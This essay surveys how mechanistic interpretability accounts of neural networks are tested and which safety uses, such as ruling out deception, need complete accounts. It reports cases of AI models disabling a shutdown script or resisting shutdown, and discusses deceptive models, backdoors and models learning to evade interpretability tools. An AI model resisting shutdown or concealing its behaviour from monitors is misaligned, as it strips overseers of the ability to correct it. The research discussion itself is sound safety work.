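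Some of what it omits could matter for safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in its input. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though methods that examine its activations directly can detect it. The researchers don't know how often this happens, but it hasn't visibly hindered their audits so far.

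Human vocabulary may also limit the descriptions. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts. If so, an English label for a machine's concept will be wrong in some cases, however carefully an agent refines it. They propose coining words for concepts that are precise but general enough to reuse. As a first demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

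Both words express ideas that people already had. Naming a concept that comes from the machine is harder. To learn the word, people would need examples of when the concept applies and some account of what the network does with it, which amounts to a deep description of the feature. That effort would be worthwhile for a feature that appears in thousands of circuits, because every later description could use the word. But if descriptions relied on a million new words, they would be short and nobody could learn the vocabulary needed to read them.

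## Testing an account of a whole mechanism

An account of how a network's parts work together can be wrong even if the description of each part is correct. It might leave out a part, include one that does nothing, or list steps that the network doesn't follow. Researchers test such accounts mainly by changing activations and observing the effect on the output.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain set of parts produces a behaviour. She can remove those parts and see whether the behaviour disappears, or remove everything else and see whether it survives. Barez and colleagues express the results as two scores:

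necessity = 1 − M(without the parts) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(with only the parts) / M(full model)

M measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour, averaged over many inputs. Suppose M is the probability of the right answer, and it is 0.8 for the full model, 0.2 with the parts removed and 0.6 with only the parts kept. Necessity is then 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%, and sufficiency is 0.6/0.8 = 75%.

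Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of randomly chosen sets of the same size. They also suggest measuring specificity, the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If removing the parts lowers the target behaviour by 0.6 and three control behaviours by 0.4 in total, specificity is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 60%. Without this check, a part that nearly everything in the network depends on would look like the mechanism for each behaviour.

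Both scores can mislead. Necessity is low when another part takes over from the missing one, even if the missing part normally produces the behaviour by itself. Sufficiency can exceed 100% when the network also contains parts that work against the behaviour. The six parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found for "The princess lost" make "her" more likely than the full model does, so their sufficiency is 0.895/0.586 = 153%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a similar score and reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. As the researchers lowered the threshold for including features, the score approached 1 slowly and unevenly.

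### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known test case is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that end with an indirect object. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two raw scores, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

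A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and writing down the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that do roughly this. Some detect that "John" has appeared before. Others stop the final heads, called "name movers", from attending to "John", so the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

They judged the circuit by three criteria:

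- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model does.
- Completeness: the circuit contains every part that the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no irrelevant parts.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, which normally don't copy the name but start doing so when researchers knock out the regular ones. A circuit without the backups would still answer "Mary". To detect the omission, someone would have to knock out the regular name movers in both the circuit and the full model. The model would still often give the name, but the circuit would not. Wang and colleagues also found heads that push against the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. A circuit that left those out would do better on the task than the model does.

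The circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. It also does not explain the MLPs, although the behaviour depends on them. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

### What to put in place of a missing part

Later layers take input from an attention head, so researchers who want to remove the head have to replace its output with another value. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, and later parts of the model may depend on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages instead.

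An average preserves whatever its source sentences have in common. Had the researchers averaged over sentences like the one about Mary and John, the replacement would still have contained the information that one name appears twice, which is part of what the circuit has to compute. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. This removes the information about the repeated name but keeps the grammar, so the circuit doesn't have to account for how the model recognises the grammar.

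The researchers who built OpenAI's weight-sparse models used a somewhat harder test, with the averages taken from all the training text. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, circuits in those models explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The circuit for names needs more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers trained the sparse models to be easy to interpret.

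The replacement value is one of six choices that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies in tests of this kind:

| Choice | Some options | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLPs, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| What to change | Parts, or connections between them | Parts |
| Replacement value | Zero, average, noise, value from another input | Average |
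| Positions in the text | All, or specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a damaged one | Damage a normal run |
| Where to intervene | In the circuit, or in everything else | In everything else |

Two teams can therefore report different faithfulness scores for the same circuit even if neither made a mistake, and readers can tell little from a score unless they know all six choices.

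### Causal scrubbing

Averages have another drawback, which is that they can put a network in a state that never occurs. If a neuron is always either 0 or 1, its average might be 0.5, and nothing in training determined what later layers should do with that value. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses only activations that the network really produces. In simplified form, it works like this:

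1. For each part, state which inputs the hypothesis treats as equivalent.
2. Take a test input and, for each part, pick another input at random from those equivalent to it.
3. Replace the part's activation with its activation on the other input. If the hypothesis says a part is irrelevant, any input will do.
4. Run the rest of the network, repeat for many test inputs, and compare the average loss with the original loss.

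If the hypothesis is right, the replacements change only things that don't matter, and the loss stays about the same.

Suppose a small network receives three bits, a, b and c, and outputs whether the number of ones is odd or even. The hypothesis is that part P detects whether a and b differ, part Q passes on c, and the output combines the two. For the input (1, 0, 1), the correct output is "even". Since a and b differ in this input, we can replace P's activation with its activation on any other input in which they differ, such as (0, 1, 0). We can replace Q's activation with its activation on any other input in which c is 1, such as (1, 1, 1). Both of these other inputs have an odd number of ones, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "even" after both replacements.

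Suppose the network normally gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, so its loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. Under the correct hypothesis, the loss stays at 0.01. Suppose someone instead claims that P only passes on a. Testing this claim on (1, 0, 1) means taking P's activation from any input in which a is 1. In half of those inputs b is also 1, so P has the wrong value, the right answer gets a probability of 0.01, and the loss is 4.61. The average loss rises to about 2.31, and the hypothesis fails.

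A vague hypothesis passes the test easily. If someone claims only that P depends on a, b and c in some way, no two inputs are equivalent under that hypothesis, so each activation is replaced with itself and the loss cannot change. A low loss is impressive only when many inputs are equivalent under the hypothesis. This is another form of the trade-off between accuracy and length.

The words used to describe a part don't affect the result either. "P is active when a and b differ" and "P is active when a and b are equal" sort the inputs into the same two groups, so causal scrubbing gives them the same score, even though one is false.

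### Swapping values between inputs

If a hypothesis is correct, causal scrubbing should leave the output the same. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed from 2021, instead tests predictions of how the output will change. Here the account is a small program, with a mapping from each of its variables to activations in the network.

The main test is the interchange intervention. The researcher takes a variable's value from the program's run on one input and inserts it into the run on another. She makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether the program and the network give the same output. In the network with three bits, she could start with (0, 0, 1), for which the answer is "odd", and take P from (1, 0, 0), where a and b differ. The program combines "a and b differ" with c = 1 and outputs "even". If P detects whether a and b differ, the network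 should also switch from "odd" to "even". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the outputs agree.

The mapping can link a variable to a single neuron or to a direction across many neurons. Geiger and colleagues later showed how to find such a direction by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains the network. Allowing directions is useful because of superposition, but it gives the researcher more freedom to find a match.

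### Checking every step

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions usually compare final outputs, so an account could pass with some of its intermediate steps wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions, or axioms, that also cover those steps. It adapts the idea from program analysis, where researchers reason about a program using a simpler approximation of it.

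They divide the network and the account into the same number of steps. After step i, the network has activations xᵢ and the account has a value sᵢ. A function αᵢ translates activations into the account's terms, and γᵢ translates back. In simplified notation, hᵢ is the account's step i, and restᵢ is the part of the network that comes after step i:

| | Account run from the start | Only step i of the account |
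|---|---|---|
| Do the intermediate values match? | αᵢ(xᵢ) = sᵢ | αᵢ(xᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)) |
| Does the network's output stay the same? | restᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = output | restᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)))) = output |

Each equation must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, where ε is the allowed error rate. The top row is a version of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. The left column matters because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the errors could together affect 20 × 5% = 100% of them, so the whole account could fail on every input even though each step is right on 95% of them.

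In their first case study, Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to solve a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Given a formula such as "(p or q) and (q or not r)", the task is to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes it true. The formulas used in the study were longer, with ten clauses and five variables, and five variables give 2⁵ = 32 choices to check. The model was right on 99.76% of the test formulas.

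In this account, the first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer check choices of values for the variables. If any of these neurons is active, the model outputs that the formula can be true. The account includes two descriptions of the neurons. The simple one lists the choices that activate each neuron. The detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent choices that make a neuron less active.

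| Upper limit on the error rate | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The account gives the wrong states for the neurons | 31% | 18% |
| Using the account's states changes the model's answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple version predicts the neurons less accurately but preserves the answers slightly better, so someone who compared only outputs would choose the less accurate account of what happens inside the model. The answers also depended on how the researchers translated the account back into activations. They counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but inserted a value of 2 for each active neuron. Without this amplification, the error rates in the second row rose to about 13% and 25%.

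The second case study is the network that does clock arithmetic with waves. The original study had tested single steps of the wave account but not how errors build up across steps. Palumbo and colleagues tested both and found no mismatches. But the network's intermediate values are continuous and almost never match exactly, so the test needs a rule for when two values count as the same. For the middle step, they counted two values as the same if both led to the same later results. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the middle step failed on every input. The perfect score for that step therefore depends on a definition of "same" that refers to later results, and they acknowledge that such definitions weaken the test of internal behaviour.

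### One network, thousands of accounts

Several incompatible accounts may pass the same test, which is a harder problem than deciding whether any one of them passes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

One of the networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning pieces of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent labelings on average, for a total of 45,543 accounts.

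Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that matches it. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These algorithms have different intermediate steps. If both inputs are 1, "A or B" and "both" are true in the first algorithm, while "A without B" and "B without A" are false in the second. They tested only these two algorithms out of 56 candidates, and found mappings with perfect interchange accuracy for both, 159 in total.

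The median number of accounts (labelled circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer accounts, presumably because they had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

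These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four cases, apart from added noise, so many different gates behave identically on all of them. A language model receives far more varied inputs, and each new input can rule out some accounts. The search for circuits also tests only whether a piece of the network can do the job alone. Several of the 85 circuits might work side by side, like the regular and backup name movers, and each would then be an incomplete account rather than a rival one. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that intervenes on the whole network. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may differ, but they want anyone who expects the problem to disappear to show why it would.

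*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

Lan and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) suggesting that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative. Suppose an early layer of the network with three bits still contains all the information about a, b and c. A sufficiently complicated mapping could read the three bits, calculate whatever variable the researcher's program needs, and pick new activations that lead to the output the program predicts. Almost any program would then match the network. We would learn little about the network's calculations from the high score, because it would reflect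 those done by the mapping.

### Possible replies

One reply is to restrict the mapping, for instance to a linear one that matches each variable to a direction in the activations. A linear mapping is too simple to do most calculations itself, so a match is better evidence about the network. But a true account could fail this test if the network doesn't store the relevant variables along directions, and researchers have found some representations that aren't stored that way. Researchers also haven't agreed on how complex a mapping can be before it does the calculation instead of the network.

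Another option is to require several tests at once. The full theoretical form of causal abstraction is stricter than interchange accuracy, because every state of the network must have a place in the account, and any part left out needs a causal justification. Many of the 85 XOR circuits might fail such a requirement. Méloux and colleagues are less hopeful about choosing the smallest circuit. They see little reason to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron, and in their experiments, choosing by size didn't narrow the accounts down to one.

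The third is to stop asking for a unique account and settle for prediction and control. In an earlier debate about learned mappings, critics showed that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, so a successful swap may misrepresent how the model usually works. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed them to predict and manipulate the model. Physicists accept a similar lack of uniqueness in classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different underlying quantities but give the same predictions.

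But the two versions of mechanics agree on every prediction, whereas two accounts of a network may agree only on the inputs that someone has tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then represent "doctor" or "male", and both accounts fit the text equally well. The model is biased if the neuron represents "doctor", because it then infers gender from a profession, but it may not be if the neuron represents "male". Sentences about women who are doctors, or men who aren't, would distinguish the two accounts.

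Anyone who judges an account of a mechanism only by its predictions has to test them on inputs unlike those that suggested the account. Lee and colleagues ask that claims about mechanisms be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They find that many current claims fall short, because intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as intervening on a different feature.

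### How far existing methods are from full marks

Leo Gao's December 2025 remark that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures applies to circuits as well as descriptions. He wants researchers to be able to apply causal scrubbing, or an improved successor, to a circuit without making the model perform worse. His team's sparse circuits pass only the test with averages, which he considers weaker. He adds that a circuit that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an older one that met a looser standard, so researchers have little incentive to write the paper unless the field learns to value rigour.

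A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that even one question about a model could be answered perfectly, because that would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter had once hoped that informal arguments could come close, but became less optimistic because some models repair themselves after damage and some attention heads make the right answer less likely. Both effects appear in GPT-2's circuit for names, even though the model is small and the behaviour is simple.

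### Five dimensions without pass marks

If no single test is enough, researchers need some way to combine several. Barez and colleagues propose that every study report on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts explain? | Share of prompts on which removing them has a noticeable effect |
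| Stability | Does the result survive a new random seed or a paraphrase? | Similarity of the parts found with different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | The scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

"Completeness" has a looser meaning here than it does for Wang and colleagues, who wanted a circuit to include every part that the model uses. A circuit without the backup name movers could score well under the looser definition.

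The last dimension is the only one that directly tests human understanding. If people predict a model's answers correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% of the time with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Such studies are slow and expensive, and an explanation that makes sense to interpretability researchers may make no sense to a doctor who uses the model.

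Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. They suggest setting them from experience and call their framework a starting point for standardisation. The choice of threshold can decide the result. Suppose that removing a circuit lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on four prompts. The circuit covers 75% of the prompts if an effect of 0.1 counts as noticeable, but only 25% if the minimum is 0.5. A threshold that suits a study of grammar might be much too low for a study of deception, so thresholds would have to depend on how people intend to use the explanation.

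### Statistical guarantees

Researchers can at least establish how reliable a score is. They usually test a few thousand inputs and report a single score. Some check the score during testing and stop when it looks good, or change the test to look for failures, either of which can distort the score.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as the average result over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and calculates a range that probably contains that average. For a fixed number of tests, a simple version of the calculation is

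n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2w²)

where n is the number of tests, w is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the range is wrong. With δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 tests and a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400. This version doesn't allow the researcher to stop early. The full method does, because its ranges remain valid however often she checks the results. She can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as she gives each one less weight to make up for testing it more often.

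Asiaee applied the method to circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. The researcher runs a prompt with the wrong names, restores the circuit's activations from a run with the right ones, and measures how much of the normal behaviour returns. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97% on average, and 357 tests were enough to certify that the true figure is at least 95%. But a circuit of three name movers, the heads that copy the name to the output, recovered 96%. Restoring these heads supplies the answer, so a researcher who understands only this last step, and not how the model found the name, can still get a high score, even a certified one.

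The method also shows how much a score depends on the severity of the test. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When interventions swapped about 10% of the remaining neurons between images, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time. When they swapped about half, agreement fell to 69%.

Asiaee says that the method doesn't establish whether an account describes the right mechanism. All 159 mappings for the XOR network would get perfect scores with narrow margins of error. The guarantee also concerns an average, so it can't rule out rare failures. Ruling them out would require a proof that covers every input.

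### Shared audits

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can attach failed replications and small counterexamples to a paper at any time after publication. Much useful criticism of this kind is scattered across forum threads and private messages, where later readers may never find it. Practices that prove useful on the platform could become guidelines, like biologists' minimum reporting standards for gene-expression experiments.

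They also propose recording which earlier claims, assumptions and experiments each new claim depends on. If someone found that a circuit passed its tests only because of the replacement value, readers could trace which later conclusions relied on that circuit. The platform is still a proposal and would depend on researchers volunteering their time. Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist for correctness, since a study can meet all of them and still be wrong.

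## Which uses need a complete account

An account that fails the strictest of these tests can still be good enough for some purposes. Much depends on whether the purpose is to find a fault in a model or to show that it has none.

Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with a neural network that has 1,000 features. An auditor finds a feature that responds to certain postcodes and lowers the applicant's score. She changes its activation in a few hundred applications, and the decisions change as she predicted. She has found a fault, even though she can't explain the other 999 features.

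Suppose the bank wants to show that the network never uses postcodes. Describing 999 of the network's 1,000 features isn't enough, because the last one may respond to postcodes. Even describing all 1,000 may not be enough, because several harmless-looking features can together reveal where someone lives, and part of the computation may bypass the features.

If F(p, x) means that part p (or a combination of parts) does the forbidden thing on input x, the two claims are

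there is a fault: F(p, x) for some p and some x

there is no fault: not F(p, x), for every p and every x

A single example is enough to prove that a model has a fault, but proving that it has none requires describing the whole model or showing that whatever remains undescribed can't matter.

A partial search that finds nothing is still evidence, but its strength depends on where faults tend to be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the network has a fault, and the auditor examines 90% of the network without finding one. If the fault is equally likely to be anywhere, she had a 10% chance of missing it, so the probability that it exists falls to

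(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

But if 90% of faults are in the 10% that she couldn't describe, it only falls to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%

The second case may better describe language models. When Anthropic's researchers traced a scrambled-spelling request for malware, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term. A model that actively concealed something would make the search even harder.

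### The uses Sharkey expected

Sharkey hoped that auditors could start from a worrying feature and trace it back through earlier features to the inputs that might activate it, instead of guessing. Developers could compare alignment methods by what each one changes inside a model. They could delete particular knowledge, or keep only a short list of approved abilities. They could also predict abilities that nobody has yet got a model to display, for instance because the model has all the representations that a cyberattack would need.

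Two further uses involve training. Developers could monitor a model as it learns, using a second model to revise the existing descriptions after each change to the weights. They could also penalise features they don't want. This is risky because the network might learn to do the same thing in a form the interpretability method can't detect.

Sharkey guessed, as an illustration, that detecting deception might involve explaining only 0.0001% of the network, while methods that stay reliable under training might require "99.99...99%". Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features for one layer of GPT-4, and 0.0001% of that is 16 features. But someone first has to work out which 16, and monitoring them would only catch deception that uses them. The small figure is therefore plausible for catching a known kind of deception, but not for showing that a model is free of deception.

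### Hubinger's levels of transparency

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had drawn a similar distinction in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). His "best-case" transparency means explaining a piece of the model that the researcher has picked, such as one attention head. "Worst-case" transparency means finding out whether something exists anywhere in the model. One commenter suggested the clearer names "partial" and "comprehensive".

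Hubinger also asks whether an explanation stays correct when developers train on it. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this. If the tool is robust to training, the model has stopped caring about gold coins. If it isn't, the model may have learned to represent them in a way the tool misses.

Finally, he separates deceptive models from others. In his sense, a deceptive model understands that it is in training and behaves well in order to get through it. Combining these distinctions gives eight levels, roughly in order of difficulty:

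1. Best-case inspection: explain chosen parts of a trained model.
2. Best-case training process: explain why those parts developed.
3. Best-case robust-to-training: explain chosen parts in a way that stays correct when developers train on the explanation.
4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models: determine whether a property exists anywhere in the model.
5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models: explain how such a property developed.
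6. Worst-case robust-to-training, non-deceptive models: train a property out of the whole model without merely hiding it.
7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models: detect deception as it develops, even if the model tries to conceal it.
8. Worst-case robust-to-training, deceptive models: train the deception away.

Most published work on circuits belongs to level 1. Hubinger considers that level necessary for all the others, but he doesn't think it directly helps much with deception. The deception could be in parts nobody has explained, or in how well-understood parts interact.

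The tools at levels 4 and 5 work only on models that aren't deceptive, and finding out whether a model is deceptive requires level 7. To get around this, Hubinger suggests using level 6 to rule out something that deception depends on. For instance, a model that can't plan far ahead may never become deceptive, so developers would enforce short planning horizons from the start, while the tools still work. This fails if there is another route to deception. Hubinger notes that a model with a short horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so act like a model with a long one.

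He expects level 6 to be easier than level 7 because gradient descent is simpler than a deceptive model. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that researchers could study. A deceptive model could decide to behave well until something very strange happened, even without knowing how anyone was inspecting it. The order is a matter of judgment, though, and the commenter who proposed the new names doubted that understanding the training process would help much with making tools robust to training.

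### What each use requires

Sharkey gave figures for only two uses, and Hubinger didn't sort his levels by use. The table combines their ideas with the distinction between finding a fault and ruling one out, and its levels are approximate.

| Use | What to describe | How completely | A test that would show it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fault | The parts that cause it | One correct local explanation | Changing those parts changes the behaviour as predicted, including on new inputs | 1 |
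| Show that a fault is absent | Every part that could cause it | Everything, or a proven limit on what the rest can do | Auditors miss none of the faults that others have planted, or a proof covers all inputs | 4, or 7 if the model may be deceptive |
| Compare alignment methods | The same property in each trained model | Enough that the gaps don't favour one method | The comparison predicts which model behaves better in unfamiliar situations | 1 to 4 |
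| Delete knowledge or an ability | Every route by which the model uses it | All of those routes, but little else | Rephrasing and light retraining don't bring it back, and other abilities survive | 4 |
| Keep only approved abilities | The approved abilities | All of each one, if developers delete the rest | The reduced model still works, and nobody can get it to do anything else | 4 |
| Predict an ability | The parts it needs and how they combine | Partly, to predict that it exists; almost fully, to rule it out | Someone later gets the model to display it, or determined attempts fail | 1 or 4 |
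| Monitor training | What changed and why | As fully as the purpose of the monitoring requires | Warnings come before the behaviour appears | 2, 5 or 7 |
| Train against unwanted features | Every form in which they could return | Almost fully | A method that played no part in training finds no trace of them | 3, 6 or 8 |

Several uses appear at more than one level because the goal can be modest or strict. For example, a developer who wrongly predicts that a model has an ability raises a false alarm, but may release a dangerous model after wrongly ruling an ability out.

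Keeping only approved abilities has an advantage over the other strict uses because developers delete everything they can't describe, so they don't have to show that it is harmless. But the model also loses whatever useful work the deleted parts were doing.

### How to prove a negative

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability will ever provide strong assurance that a model isn't deceptive. He writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that he used to believe otherwise, persuaded by the argument that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processing should be much harder.

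Nanda now thinks this argument demands more rigour from tests of behaviour than from interpretability, which has serious problems of its own. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model. But if they find no deception circuit, it is unclear whether the model lacks one or they missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out.

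A commenter proposed a solution that resembles keeping only approved abilities. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part alone, without the 0.1% that might contain the deception. This reduced model might still be capable enough to do research, including on the part left out.

The idea is attractive if 99.9% refers to loss recovered. In the earlier example, where the loss was 3.00 for the original model and 8.00 after ablation, the reduced model would have a loss of 3.005 and perform like a model trained with about 97% of the original's compute. But existing methods are far from this. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts that mattered for each input, their decomposed model performed at best like one trained with 12% of the original's compute. Another commenter knew of no explanation that accounts for more than roughly 20 to 50% of even the tiny component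 it covers.

The meaning of "understand" here was also disputed. The exact strengths of a reconstruction's features can carry information that isn't in their labels, so the reduced model might still contain the deception. Many rules that each make sense could also have an unexpected effect together.

Nanda recommends several imperfect safeguards instead of one that has to be nearly perfect. Suppose a behavioural test and an interpretability method each miss 20% of deceptive models. If their errors are independent, only 4% of deceptive models (0.2 × 0.2) get past both, but if they miss the same models, 20% still do. Interpretability is valuable here because it may catch deceptive models that other methods miss, and it can do that without explaining the whole model.

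He makes an exception for research by AI systems. He doesn't feel able to predict what huge numbers of capable AIs would find if they worked on interpretability.

### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering, partly because progress had been disappointing. Larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, but the error shows no sign of disappearing. Models also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. An agent that uses tools over many steps, with chance affecting each step, is also much harder to explain than a single prediction.

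The team argues that partial understanding is already useful. Its main example is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a simple intervention on the model's activations helped reveal misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

It proposes that researchers judge methods by how well they perform a task. Researchers would start from a long-term aim, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests, and choose a task they can measure on today's models. They would try the simplest methods first, including changes to the prompt, and develop a new method only if those failed.

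This advice comes from the team's experience in 2024, when it spent much of the year making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations better. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. The team learned more once it tried the autoencoders on tasks. It had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In a talk from the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described sparse autoencoders as good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind.

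One of the team's investigations needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it received a warning that it would be shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which could look like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

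That is good evidence about Gemini's behaviour in that situation, but it doesn't show that confusion is the only reason models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind reports that Palisade found some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. The team couldn't investigate why, because those models are closed.

The team suspects that networks have clear structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. The team is willing to ignore the messy rules, or limit their influence, and accept an incomplete understanding. That is reasonable for finding faults, but showing that a fault is absent requires more than ignoring the messy rules, and the team doesn't claim to have a general way to limit their influence. Nanda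 regards proving that a model contains no deception as only one narrow way interpretability could help.

Success on a task can mislead researchers too. A lie detector might score perfectly on a test set where the model writes "I should lie now" before lying, but fail when a model lies without announcing it. The team therefore advises researchers to keep checking whether success on the task still means progress towards the long-term aim.

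Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), also want to judge interpretability by the decisions it supports. They score research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well it demonstrates that the action works, and they note that even a partial insight can rule out hypotheses. But they also ask whether anyone could credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Even if interpretability is judged by practical results, a fuller account is still needed when a decision depends on something being absent.

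### The ambitious position

Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* a few days after the Google DeepMind team's announcement. He gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully.

Deeper understanding makes it easier to tell hypotheses apart. A scheming model and an honest one may behave identically in every available test. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values, each of which gives only a little information. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, and she may discover at once that several of her assumptions were wrong.

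His other reason is that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones. People who know why a safety method works can judge whether that reason still applies to a new system, but otherwise they can't tell when the method will stop working. Gao compares using a method without knowing why it works to fixing software by switching settings until the problem goes away, which may fail after the next update.

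Google DeepMind's team worries that researchers without a concrete task can fool themselves for months. Gao replies that ambitious research also gets good feedback, from measures of descriptions and circuits that leave plenty of room to improve. He suggests working up from small models, because researchers who built a fully interpretable GPT-1 (OpenAI's first GPT model) would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

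These measures track explanations, but they don't answer the objection about usefulness. A team could move from zero to 10% on a strict measure without being able to say what the improvement lets anyone do. Nanda's team had the same problem with reconstruction error. Gao's reply is strongest for uses near the bottom of the table, where a method has little value until it covers nearly everything and intermediate tasks may not show progress.

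### The replies to Gao

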